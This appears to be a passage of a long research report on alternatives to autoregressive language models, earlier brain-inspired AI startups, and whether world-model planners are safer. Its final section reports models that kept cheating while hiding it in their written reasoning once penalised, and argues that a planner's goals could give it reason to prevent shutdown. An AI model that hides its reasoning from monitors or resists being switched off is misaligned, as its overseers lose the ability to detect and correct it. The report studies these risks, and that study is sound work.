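Diffusion models do better than autoregressive ones when a developer has plenty of compute but little text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens, repeating the text up to 800 times. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further passes led to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, with no sign of overfitting. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model rarely repeats exactly the same prediction task.

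They estimated the compute at which diffusion catches up, given U different tokens of text, as

C ≈ 192 × U^2.174 FLOP.

For 100 million tokens, the formula gives 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP. For 10 trillion tokens, less than half of what Liquid AI used for LFM3-1.7B, it gives 3.5 × 10^30, or about six million times Chinchilla's compute. The formula was fitted to tiny datasets, so the second figure is very rough. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook a matched autoregressive model on coding benchmarks within about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python. That took roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far less than the 10^24 the formula gives. Ni and colleagues agree that autoregressive models can still win when fresh text is plentiful.

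A 2026 replication changed the picture. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced diffusion's advantage, then made both kinds of model harder to overfit with stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. These are their losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
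|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The last two figures are effectively tied, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound and the researchers tuned the stronger setting only for autoregressive models. Most of the advantage found in 2025 therefore seems to come from poorly tuned autoregressive training. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had already traced diffusion's data efficiency mainly to the random hiding of tokens.

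Autoregressive developers can copy that part. Xu and colleagues added partly hidden text to ordinary next-token training, and estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some tokens at random, reversed some texts and sometimes trained the model to predict a later token instead of the next one. In a small model, this combination cut the best loss from 4.015 to 3.805. In both studies, the finished model still generates text from left to right.

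### What large developers have adopted

Large developers have gone furthest with hybrid layers. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Kimi Linear from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot then used hybrid layers in a far larger model, K3, which Kimi's announcement describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Three of every four attention layers in K3 use a fixed-size memory, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but that figure also includes better data and other changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the layers. Moonshot released K3's weights in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro's in November, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

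Google has been more cautious with diffusion. It briefly released an experimental Gemini Diffusion model in May 2025 and then announced nothing more about it until June 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*. That month, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, introduced an open model that refines 256 tokens at a time and generates text up to four times as fast as ordinary models on dedicated chips. They recommend the ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most and warn that diffusion can cost more on busy cloud servers.

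Google also avoided most of the extra training cost. It started from the weights of a finished autoregressive model and skipped diffusion pretraining, according to arxiviq's summary, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. A company that already owns a strong language model can therefore try diffusion fairly cheaply. Nvidia has also built diffusion language models, including Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and Nemotron-TwoTower.

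Large developers did not follow the startups into generative world models. Nvidia launched Cosmos in January 2025 and Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 that August, both before World Labs launched Marble. Even model merging has become an ordinary step for some developers. Late in Olmo Hybrid's training, for example, the Allen Institute trained two versions on different data and merged them.

### The startups turn to scale

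The startups have moved towards the large developers as well, and most of them accept scaling but disagree about what to scale. Instead of next-token prediction, World Labs wants to scale 3D scenes and Inception wants to scale diffusion. LeCun objects to scaling language models, but V-JEPA 2 needed a huge amount of video. Liquid AI keeps its models small and scales the training text. Sakana AI has changed its position most. After years of recombining other developers' models, it plans to pretrain its own, Sawara. If the alternatives also need scale, the startups will have to compete for computing power with companies that have far more money.

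### Whether incumbents are tied to the old design

The startups can reply that large developers will struggle to follow them, because their chips, software and customers all depend on the current design. This argument has some merit. Chen and colleagues call a complete switch to diffusion impractical today, partly because developers have built their training and serving software around next-token prediction. Merrill and colleagues note that researchers do not yet agree on whether hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching.

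But Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot switched to hybrids anyway. A hybrid still reads and writes tokens from left to right, so much of the surrounding software can stay the same. Customers can also switch easily. Mercury 3 runs on Nvidia chips and accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's models, so customers can adopt it without rewriting their software, and can leave just as easily if OpenAI or Google offers something faster.

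Google's caution about diffusion may be due more to economics than to habit. A company with huge numbers of users can keep its chips fully used without diffusion, so it gains less from switching than a startup that sells quick answers to a few demanding customers. This gives Inception some protection in that market as long as customers will pay for speed and ordinary models remain slower.

JEPA best supports the startups' reply. Meta developed V-JEPA 2 and had the money to scale it, but it put far more into a new team pursuing superintelligence, and LeCun left. Large developers seem least likely to copy AMI Labs, because its approach would require them to change both the data and the prediction target. AMI Labs' approach also has the least evidence that its advantage would survive at scale. Training JEPAs and video generators on equal, increasing budgets and comparing their success rates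 on the same robot tasks would help settle whether it would.

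## How earlier alternative AI startups fared: Vicarious, Numenta and others

Like AMI Labs, earlier well-funded companies believed that the dominant kind of AI lacked a proper model of the world. Vicarious and Numenta tried to build one by copying principles of the brain, and Geometric Intelligence tried to build systems that learn from far less data. None of the three overtook the methods it set out to replace. DeepMind, which started in the same year as Vicarious and looked just as unpromising, did succeed, though mostly after Google bought it.

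### Vicarious and the recursive cortical network

Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in California in 2010 to build software with human-like general intelligence. They thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, needed too many examples because it started from a blank slate. They believed evolution has given the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, built-in assumptions that make learning much faster. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) calls these assumptions "scaffolding".

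The company tried to build such assumptions into a vision program called the recursive cortical network (RCN). *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) explains that RCN represents an object's outline separately from its surface, much as people can recognise a banana in rainbow colours. It builds outlines in layers, from short contours to whole letters. Each part can shift a little, but links between neighbouring parts make them shift together, so the outline doesn't break up.

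To read a word, RCN works upwards from contours to possible letters, then back down to find the combination that best explains the whole picture. In a squashed "un" made of ten short contours, for example, an "m" might match seven contours, while "u" and "n" match five each, so "m" looks best at first. But "u" and "n" together explain all ten, so RCN chooses "un". George and colleagues concede that no efficient method guarantees even approximately correct answers in a network with loops like RCN's. They chose the order of the upward and downward steps partly by studying the brain.

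In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots, 90% of the time. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims of this kind, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Vicarious did not publish the full method until 2017, in *Science*. A single model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. It reached 90% only when the researchers tuned it to one style. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, Inside Science reported, but a bot that solves only about 1% makes a CAPTCHA useless.

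The abstract of *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* also reports that RCN beat deep networks at reading text in photographs with 300 times less training data. (Science Friday's *Could This AI Mean the Death of CAPTCHA* gives a figure of 5,000, perhaps from another comparison.) This was an achievement, but data efficiency matters little for this task because a program can generate as many pictures of words as a neural network needs. Letters also suit RCN unusually well because there are few of them and their outlines matter much more than their surfaces.

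### From CAPTCHAs to warehouse robots

Live Science noted that many websites had already moved from text CAPTCHAs to pictures or mouse tracking by the time the *Science* paper came out. Vicarious had always intended its work on CAPTCHAs as a step towards general intelligence, and described its technology to early industrial partners as "a very long-term bet". But it increasingly worked on robots, and by the end it was what its investor DCVC called a "robots-as-a-service" business, which automated the packing, picking and stacking of goods in warehouses.

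Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious in 2022. Vicarious had raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). Intrinsic did not disclose the price, so it is unclear whether the investors got their money back. Phoenix and most of the team joined Intrinsic, while George took a smaller group to DeepMind, according to Intrinsic's *Mission momentum*. Within a year, Intrinsic laid off 40 people, nearly a fifth of its staff, The Information reported. Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in March 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Alphabet buys back robotics company Intrinsic* (2026).

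As late as 2020, George and colleagues expected models like RCN to win in the long run because they learned from less data and generalised better. As one example of common sense, they gave a person who hears that Sally hammered a nail into the floor and knows the nail is vertical. Ordinary chatbots now answer questions about such inferences, after learning from far more text than any person could read.

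### Numenta and hierarchical temporal memory

George had co-founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot. Hawkins argued that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere and so probably runs one general learning procedure, which a company could copy. Numenta's version of this procedure was hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), which learns to predict sequences.

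A typical HTM network has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. Each input activates about 40 columns, and the preceding inputs determine which cells in those columns become active. The B in the sequence "A, B, C" activates the same columns as the B in "X, B, D" but different cells, so the network can predict C in one case and D in the other. Cells that predict correctly strengthen their connections to the cells that were active a moment earlier. The network learns continuously from a stream of data without backpropagation.

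Numenta's main use for HTM was detecting anomalies, such as a server about to fail. The basic score is

anomaly = 1 − (active columns that the network predicted) / (all active columns).

If the network predicted 30 of 40 active columns, the anomaly score is 0.25. Some data are always hard to predict, so the program compares recent scores with their usual level. If scores normally average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a recent average of 0.25 is three standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time.

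In 2017, Numenta's researchers reported that HTM scored 70.1 on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, where a perfect detector gets 100. A rival open-source detector scored 69.9, Twitter's detector 47.1, and a simple check for values unlikely under a bell curve 39.6. HTM was useful for detecting anomalies, but Numenta had designed the test. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that popular anomaly benchmarks, including Numenta's, had so many trivial or mislabelled examples that published comparisons might be unreliable. HTM also never came close to matching deep learning on images or language.

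Numenta then applied another observation about the brain, that few neurons are active at once, to ordinary neural networks. If only 5% of a network's parameters and 10% of the numbers passing through it are nonzero, only 0.5% of the multiplications affect the result, so in principle a computer can do 200 times less work by skipping the rest. In 2021 Numenta reported a speed-up of more than 100 times for a small speech-recognition network on a programmable chip. Graphics processors usually gain much less because the nonzero numbers are scattered irregularly. Numenta, which had 20 employees, began advertising better performance for "today's AI systems", although it had once hoped to replace them.

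### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins kept pursuing the original aim. In his thousand-brains theory, each of the many thousands of columns in the neocortex learns complete models of objects, and the columns vote to reach a joint conclusion. For example, a fingertip on a curved surface could be touching a cup, a can or a ball. If the finger moves down and meets a handle, only the cup fits both the sensations and the movement between them. When several fingers touch the object, their columns can identify it faster by comparing their remaining candidates.

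Monty, the first program built this way, consists of separate learning modules that exchange messages in a common format. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tested it on recognising household objects and their orientation. Monty updates only its model of the object it is sensing, and only at the sensed location, so learning new objects need not overwrite old ones. It also needed less computation than deep networks, especially when it chose its movements efficiently. Recognising single household objects is far from general intelligence, and the study did not test learning without labels, which Monty's design is meant to allow. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty as a simple, first-generation system.

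In January 2025 Numenta turned the Thousand Brains Project into an independent nonprofit with a team of seven under Viviane Clay. Hawkins stayed on as adviser and board member, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins said it planned to expand its community, build a platform and add capabilities in 2026. Its approach is still at the research stage, twenty years after Numenta began.

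### Geometric Intelligence

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014. Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, argued that some problems will never have enough data for it. The company's software, Xprop, learned new visual tasks from significantly fewer examples, according to an MIT Technology Review article that TechYes (2016) quotes.

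Uber bought the company in December 2016 for an undisclosed sum. Marinova (2016) reported in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You’ve Never Heard Of* that it had 15 staff and had never published research or offered a product. At the time of the sale, it still would not explain its technology, according to Metz (2016) in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*. Uber put Marcus in charge of a new AI lab, but he left the post within months, and Uber closed the lab in 2020. Xprop was never tested publicly. The startup's people had more influence than its software. Jeff Clune, one of its researchers, later co-wrote Sakana AI's papers on the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

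### DeepMind's unfashionable start

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, which DeepMind later called "a very unfashionable area" at the time. Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026) lists good reasons to say no, including the lack of a product, revenue or a path to revenue. All of these also applied to Vicarious in 2010, so an investor could not have used them to choose between the two companies.

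DeepMind combined neural networks with reinforcement learning. In its best-known early work, a network looked at the screen of an Atari game and estimated the future score for each possible move. Training pushed each estimate towards

points just won + γ × best estimate for the next screen,

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later points count a little less. If a move wins 1 point, the best next estimate is 5 and γ is 0.99, the target is 5.95. In December 2013 DeepMind reported that one network design, with the same settings throughout, had beaten earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a co-author who had been LeCun's doctoral student, has since become Google DeepMind's chief executive, as The Information's *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple* notes.

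A month later Google bought DeepMind for about $600 million. The company had raised £2 million at the start, £1.4 million of it from Peter Thiel, and its early investors made a 5,000% return, according to *DeepMind and Google*. It raised more money in later rounds before the sale, according to a comment in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently by the investor Jaan Tallinn.

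DeepMind did the work that made it famous, including the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold, after its sale to Google, using Google's money and computers. In 2019 alone it lost about £477 million, more than twice what Vicarious raised in total. DeepMind is therefore good evidence that an unfashionable idea can succeed, but weaker evidence that an independent startup can afford to develop one.

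### Neural networks as the precedent

LeCun and others who bet against the consensus can point out that neural networks were a minority approach for decades. Researchers had worked out the main training method by 1986, and LeCun's networks were reading bank cheques in the 1990s, but most of the field preferred other techniques. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest based on Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet dataset. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google soon paid $44 million for their three-person company, which had no product.

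The precedent shows that a consensus in AI can be badly wrong for a long time. But it also supports the case for scaling, because the winning network was similar to LeCun's older ones and owed much of its success to more data and faster chips. That success took 26 years from 1986, much longer than most investors would wait. Universities and large companies kept the research going in the meantime.

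| Case | Main bet | Best early result | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious | Brain-inspired structure in place of learning from scratch | Solved 57–67% of CAPTCHAs with one model | $250 million raised | Turned to warehouse robots; sold to Intrinsic in 2022 |
| Numenta | Copying the neocortex | 70.1 out of 100 on its own anomaly benchmark | No public total | Turned to speeding up neural networks; original aim continues in a nonprofit |
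| Geometric Intelligence | Learning from fewer examples | None published | Undisclosed | Sold to Uber in 2016; lab closed in 2020 |
| DeepMind | General agents that learn by trial and error | One design for seven Atari games | £2 million at first, more later | Sold to Google for about $600 million; became a leading lab |
| Neural networks | Learning features from data | 15.3% error on ImageNet in 2012 | Mostly academic and corporate research | Became the standard method |

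### Why the alternatives fell short

Companies like these can fail because their idea was wrong, because it worked only at small scale, because their benchmark didn't matter, or because they ran out of money. Each cause should leave different evidence. A wrong idea should lose to a rival when both have the same data and compute. An idea that doesn't scale should do well at first, then fall behind as it and its rivals grow. A poor benchmark leads to high scores but few uses. If money was the problem, results should still have been improving when the work stopped.

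Vicarious's clearest problem was its benchmark, since solving CAPTCHAs led neither to a product nor to a vision system that displaced neural networks. RCN probably also failed to scale, because its designers had to supply by hand much of the structure that a neural network learns. Sutton warns against something similar in "The Bitter Lesson". But without a comparison of RCN and neural networks on increasingly large collections of photographs, it's hard to tell whether RCN failed to scale or was simply wrong about most images. Lack of money may have pushed the company towards robots, though $250 million was a great deal for AI research at the time.

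Numenta had two decades to develop its ideas, so a lack of money does not explain its results. HTM worked for anomaly detection but did not extend to harder tasks, and the thousand-brains theory has not been tested enough at scale to judge. Geometric Intelligence published so little that none of the four causes can be ruled out.

All three companies also failed to foresee how much a trained language model could learn from a few examples in its prompt. They were right that deep learning needed huge amounts of data, but once a model had been trained on that data, its ability to learn from prompts made a method that learned efficiently from scratch much less valuable.

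### What a handful of cases can show

One success among four startups is very weak evidence about the odds of success. Even if the four were a random sample and one began with no view about the success rate, the 95% range for that rate would run from about 5% to 72%. But the sample is not random, because it omits companies that failed quietly and successful bets that no longer look contrarian. OpenAI, for example, held a minority view when it first bet on scaling language models, and including it would double the number of successes.

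The five cases suggest a pattern, though they are too few to confirm it. DeepMind and the neural-network researchers used methods that improved with more data and computation, while Vicarious and Geometric Intelligence mainly promised to need less. Most of today's startups look more like DeepMind in this respect. LeCun's complaint about missing world models is close to George's, but a JEPA learns its representations by the same kind of training as other neural networks, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video.

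Today's startups also have far more capital. AMI Labs raised about four times as much in one round as Vicarious did in twelve years, so it can wait longer for results and run much larger tests. A good idea is therefore less likely to fail for lack of money.

The cost of winning has also risen. Krizhevsky trained his 2012 network on two gaming graphics cards in about six days. At their top speed, that is at most

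2 × 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 520,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

Liquid AI used about 130,000 times as much to train LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone. AMI Labs may need most of its billion dollars to try to overturn the consensus, which a few academics could once do with equipment from a shop.

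## Would these systems be safer than language models?

AMI Labs makes the boldest safety claim of the five companies. Yann LeCun believes that a system that plans with a world model can only pursue the goals people give it, within limits they set. But the system can only check its plans against those goals and limits using the results it predicts, and the actual results may differ. A search through many plans also tends to favor plans whose results the system has mispredicted. A latent planner's reasoning is also harder for people to follow than that of a language model that thinks in text.

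### The claim and its premises

In an April 2025 Newsweek interview quoted by VentureBeat, LeCun, then at Meta, called systems built on JEPAs controllable because "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". He told TIME that designers could hard-wire guardrails in the same way, so that the system could not produce an output that broke them.

Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, instead wants to avoid giving AI systems goals. According to Fortune (2026), his organisation LawZero is working on a "Scientist AI" meant mainly to understand the world rather than act in it. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post in which LeCun rejected this idea. He thinks language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. In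 April, according to Brown University (2026), he added that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

LeCun's proposal amounts to a constrained search. For each possible plan a, the world model predicts the resulting states ŝ(a), and the system solves

minimise C(ŝ(a)) subject to g(ŝ(a)) ≤ 0.

C is the cost of the task and g is a guardrail. If a robot arm must stay half a metre away from people, g could be 0.5 minus the predicted distance in metres. Language models normally have no step that applies such a guardrail. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which makes bad outputs less likely but doesn't rule any out. An engineer can also change a written goal without retraining anything, for example by replacing 0.5 with 1.

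The search guarantees that g(ŝ(a)) ≤ 0, a statement about predictions. For the real distance to stay above half a metre, four more things must be true:

- Every action comes from the search.
- The world model is right about the plan that the search selects.
- The latent representation contains whatever the guardrail has to measure.
- The cost and the guardrails express what people actually want.

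LeCun's blueprint relaxes the first condition because its fast mode acts without planning, as LeWAM did in its real-robot trial. In that mode, the guarantee holds only if a separate program checks each action.

### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true cost of 10. The world model's cost predictions are right on average, but each has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one whose cost the model underestimates most.

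| Plans compared | Predicted cost of the chosen plan, on average | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 10 |

If all plans were equally good, a longer search would lower the chosen plan's predicted cost but not its true cost. Real plans differ in quality, so searching usually helps. If the true costs also varied with a standard deviation of 1, the plan chosen from 1,000 would have a predicted cost of about 5.4 and a true cost of about 7.7, and half of the apparent improvement would be real.

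Guardrails have the same weakness. Suppose one rejects any plan with a predicted cost above 7, so it ought to reject all 1,000 plans in the first example. The chance that a given plan slips through is only 0.13%, but the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99865^1000 ≈ 74%.

Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so a real search gets fewer independent chances than this.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found the effect in published world models. Using DINO-WM, they ran the usual planner on 148 simulated problems in which an agent has to get through a door in a wall, and carried out the best plan after each round of the search. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one on 52% of the problems it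 had solved at some point.

They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none. A failed plan in these tests missed its goal but didn't hurt anyone. However, a planner that wrongly predicts it will reach the far side of a wall could also wrongly predict that it will avoid hitting a person.

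In the door task, the model's predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from working ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped in that task, but not in one with a robot arm and a cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues also found a remedy, in which a small network estimates the total movement needed to get between two successive predicted states. If the plan's actions add up to 3 units but the predicted states imply only 1, the planner adds a penalty. This raised the success rate in the door task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the world model on the situations that its planner's search leads to.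 Another option is to search less. *CriticJEPA* (2026) found that a world model could distinguish between plans proposed with the goal in mind, even when its ranking of plans from its own search was uninformative.

These remedies make planners more reliable, but none guarantees that a planner's predictions will be correct. Observing the world and planning again also helps, unless the first mistake is the harmful one.

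### What a guardrail can measure

A guardrail that reads latent representations can use only the information the encoder has kept. A JEPA's training encourages it to keep what is predictable, which may not include a rare hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, makes the general point that a representation can be good enough for a task but not for safety. Its example is a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and has too little time to stop.

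*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines how many safe actions a filter must refuse in order to block unsafe ones. The filter checks each action a planner proposes and switches to a backup if the action looks unsafe. The paper groups recorded actions that have similar latent representations and movements, and defines overlap as the share of safe actions that are in a group with at least one unsafe action. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions are in such groups, the overlap is 20%, and a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 200 to block every unsafe action in the data.

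A practical filter gives each action a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The threshold is set using unsafe actions that were not used in training. With 199 of these actions and a permitted error rate of 5%, the filter uses the tenth-lowest score. A new unsafe action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through, provided it comes from the same source as the 199. If the planner can search for actions with low danger scores, as it would if the guardrail were part of its cost function, the new actions no longer resemble the old ones and the 5% limit may not hold.

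Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a simulated task in which a ball must get past a block. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels performed best. It had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. LeCun's blueprint has no separate safety encoder, because its cost module rates the states supplied by the shared perception module and world model.

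A filter that relies on a world model's predictions can also inherit the model's errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a robot entering a danger zone. When the robot approached the zone, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares recent predictions with what happened and assumes the worst outcome within that margin of error. This filter becomes more cautious after the model has been wrong, which is too late if the first error causes the accident.

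### The cost module

Even a perfect world model would not make a system safe if its cost function were wrong. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give planning agents motives that people would endorse, considers the choice of cost function an unsolved problem in LeCun's blueprint.

LeCun suggests that the fixed part of the cost module could include pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and in other people's joy. Byrnes argues that pain, hunger and curiosity could set a capable system against its users. A robot with a high cost for an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Removing the battery term would not be enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more influence and no risk of being switched off.

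LeCun's paper describes the kinder drives in only a few phrases. Byrnes imagines the obvious way to build them, in which people rate video clips by how happy the humans in them seem and a network learns to predict the ratings. A sufficiently capable planner would then search for the situation the network rates highest, which might be people drugged into constant praise. This is the same problem as with the 1,000 plans, except that the error is in the cost instead of the prediction. The learned critic adds a second set of errors that the search can exploit.

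Reading latent representations instead of images might make the ratings more robust. But Byrnes points out that people would then have to label numbers they cannot interpret, and that the encoder keeps learning while the cost module must stay fixed. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, a JEPA recovers the true variables only up to a rotation. If one encoder's first number is the distance to the nearest person, an equally good encoder's first number could be a mixture of that distance and the arm's speed. A guardrail written for the first encoder would then measure the wrong thing with the second.

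*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture, including an "Altruism Controller". It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but points out that the same is true of training language models on human ratings. In his public remarks, LeCun has not specified a cost function that would meet Byrnes's objection. He told TIME that making AI safe is a complicated engineering problem that nobody has begun to solve, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet. That position is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that these systems would be safe "by construction".

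### Verification with an explicit world model

The best argument for LeCun's side comes from researchers who want mathematical proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system satisfies that statement. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs depend on inputs, for example that a robot's software never commands more than a certain force. With a world model, it can check outcomes, such as whether the robot could injure somebody.

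Much depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
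| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed; the system is safe in every possible world |

An ordinary language model is at level 0 and a JEPA at level 1, so LeCun's approach is a small step in the right direction. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic summary of their world model as they learn, which a verifier could analyse. A JEPA's training loss does nothing to produce such a summary.

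Dalrymple and colleagues also show how a safety proof weakens if the world model may be wrong. If the model's chance of error is at most ε per step, a plan proved safe over n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that lower bound is only about 37%. LeCun uses the same formula to argue that language models must fail on long outputs.

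### Following the system's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so a person or another program can look for signs of trouble before the model acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues explain that this can work because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must use the text it writes as working memory when a chain of reasoning is long enough. They call this kind of monitoring fragile because further training could make the text less informative, and it would not work on designs that reason in latent representations.

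Google described such a loss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found much the same in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they deliberately penalised a model for writing that it meant to cheat, it kept cheating but often hid its intention. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about a language model, but it doesn't reliably reveal cheating.

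A JEPA planner doesn't produce text for an inspector to read. The inspector can read its cost function and log every plan it considered, which is more than a language model allows, but the predicted states are lists of numbers. Researchers can train small networks to find particular facts in those numbers, and Fu and colleagues report that LeWAM's latent representations contain the information it needs for control. But it is easier to find facts that researchers already know to look for than to notice an unexpected danger, and the results of Tian and colleagues show that a log of predicted costs would not have revealed the failing plans. JEPAs compare better in robotics, because vision-language-action models can also output movements without explaining each one.

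World Labs' models produce predictions that people can at least watch. But Wang and colleagues warn that realistic pictures may hide physical errors, as the Physics-IQ results suggest.

Liquid AI's LFM3 generates text from left to right, and it has no recurrent state that could carry a long calculation from token to token. Korbak's argument should therefore apply to it much as it does to a transformer. Networks with more expressive recurrent layers could do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

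Diffusion language models are harder to judge. A masked diffusion model passes readable text from one round to the next, so a developer could save every draft. But the model can fill in its answer before the reasoning that is supposed to produce it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that such models often reach the right answer by halfway through the rounds, in which case some of the reasoning may play no part in producing it. A continuous diffusion model passes on numbers instead of tokens, which would make the drafts much less readable. Inception has not disclosed which kind of diffusion Mercury 3 uses.

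### Whether existing safety methods transfer

Developers have built most of their safety methods for transformers that generate text from left to right. They train models to refuse harmful requests, test them with adversarial prompts, monitor their reasoning and look for meaningful patterns inside their layers.

Most methods for understanding and controlling language models probably work on hybrid models too. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues tried three techniques on Mamba and other recurrent models, including one for steering a model's output and one for reading its predictions at intermediate layers, and found that most of them worked. Diffusion models are a greater concern because researchers have found that safety training designed for autoregressive models can be less effective on them.

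Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to merge models, choosing merging recipes by their scores on Japanese mathematics problems. If one parent model had learned to refuse dangerous requests, that score would not have favoured merged models that kept refusing them. A developer could add a safety test to the score, but the search might then favour models that pass only because the test is flawed.

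The refusal training used for chatbots is mostly irrelevant to a robot controlled by a JEPA. Speed limits, emergency stops and independent safety filters matter more, and engineers already know how to build many of them. It is less clear what would replace refusals if AMI Labs' models were used in medicine or office work, where an emergency stop can't undo bad advice.

### Open models and self-improvement

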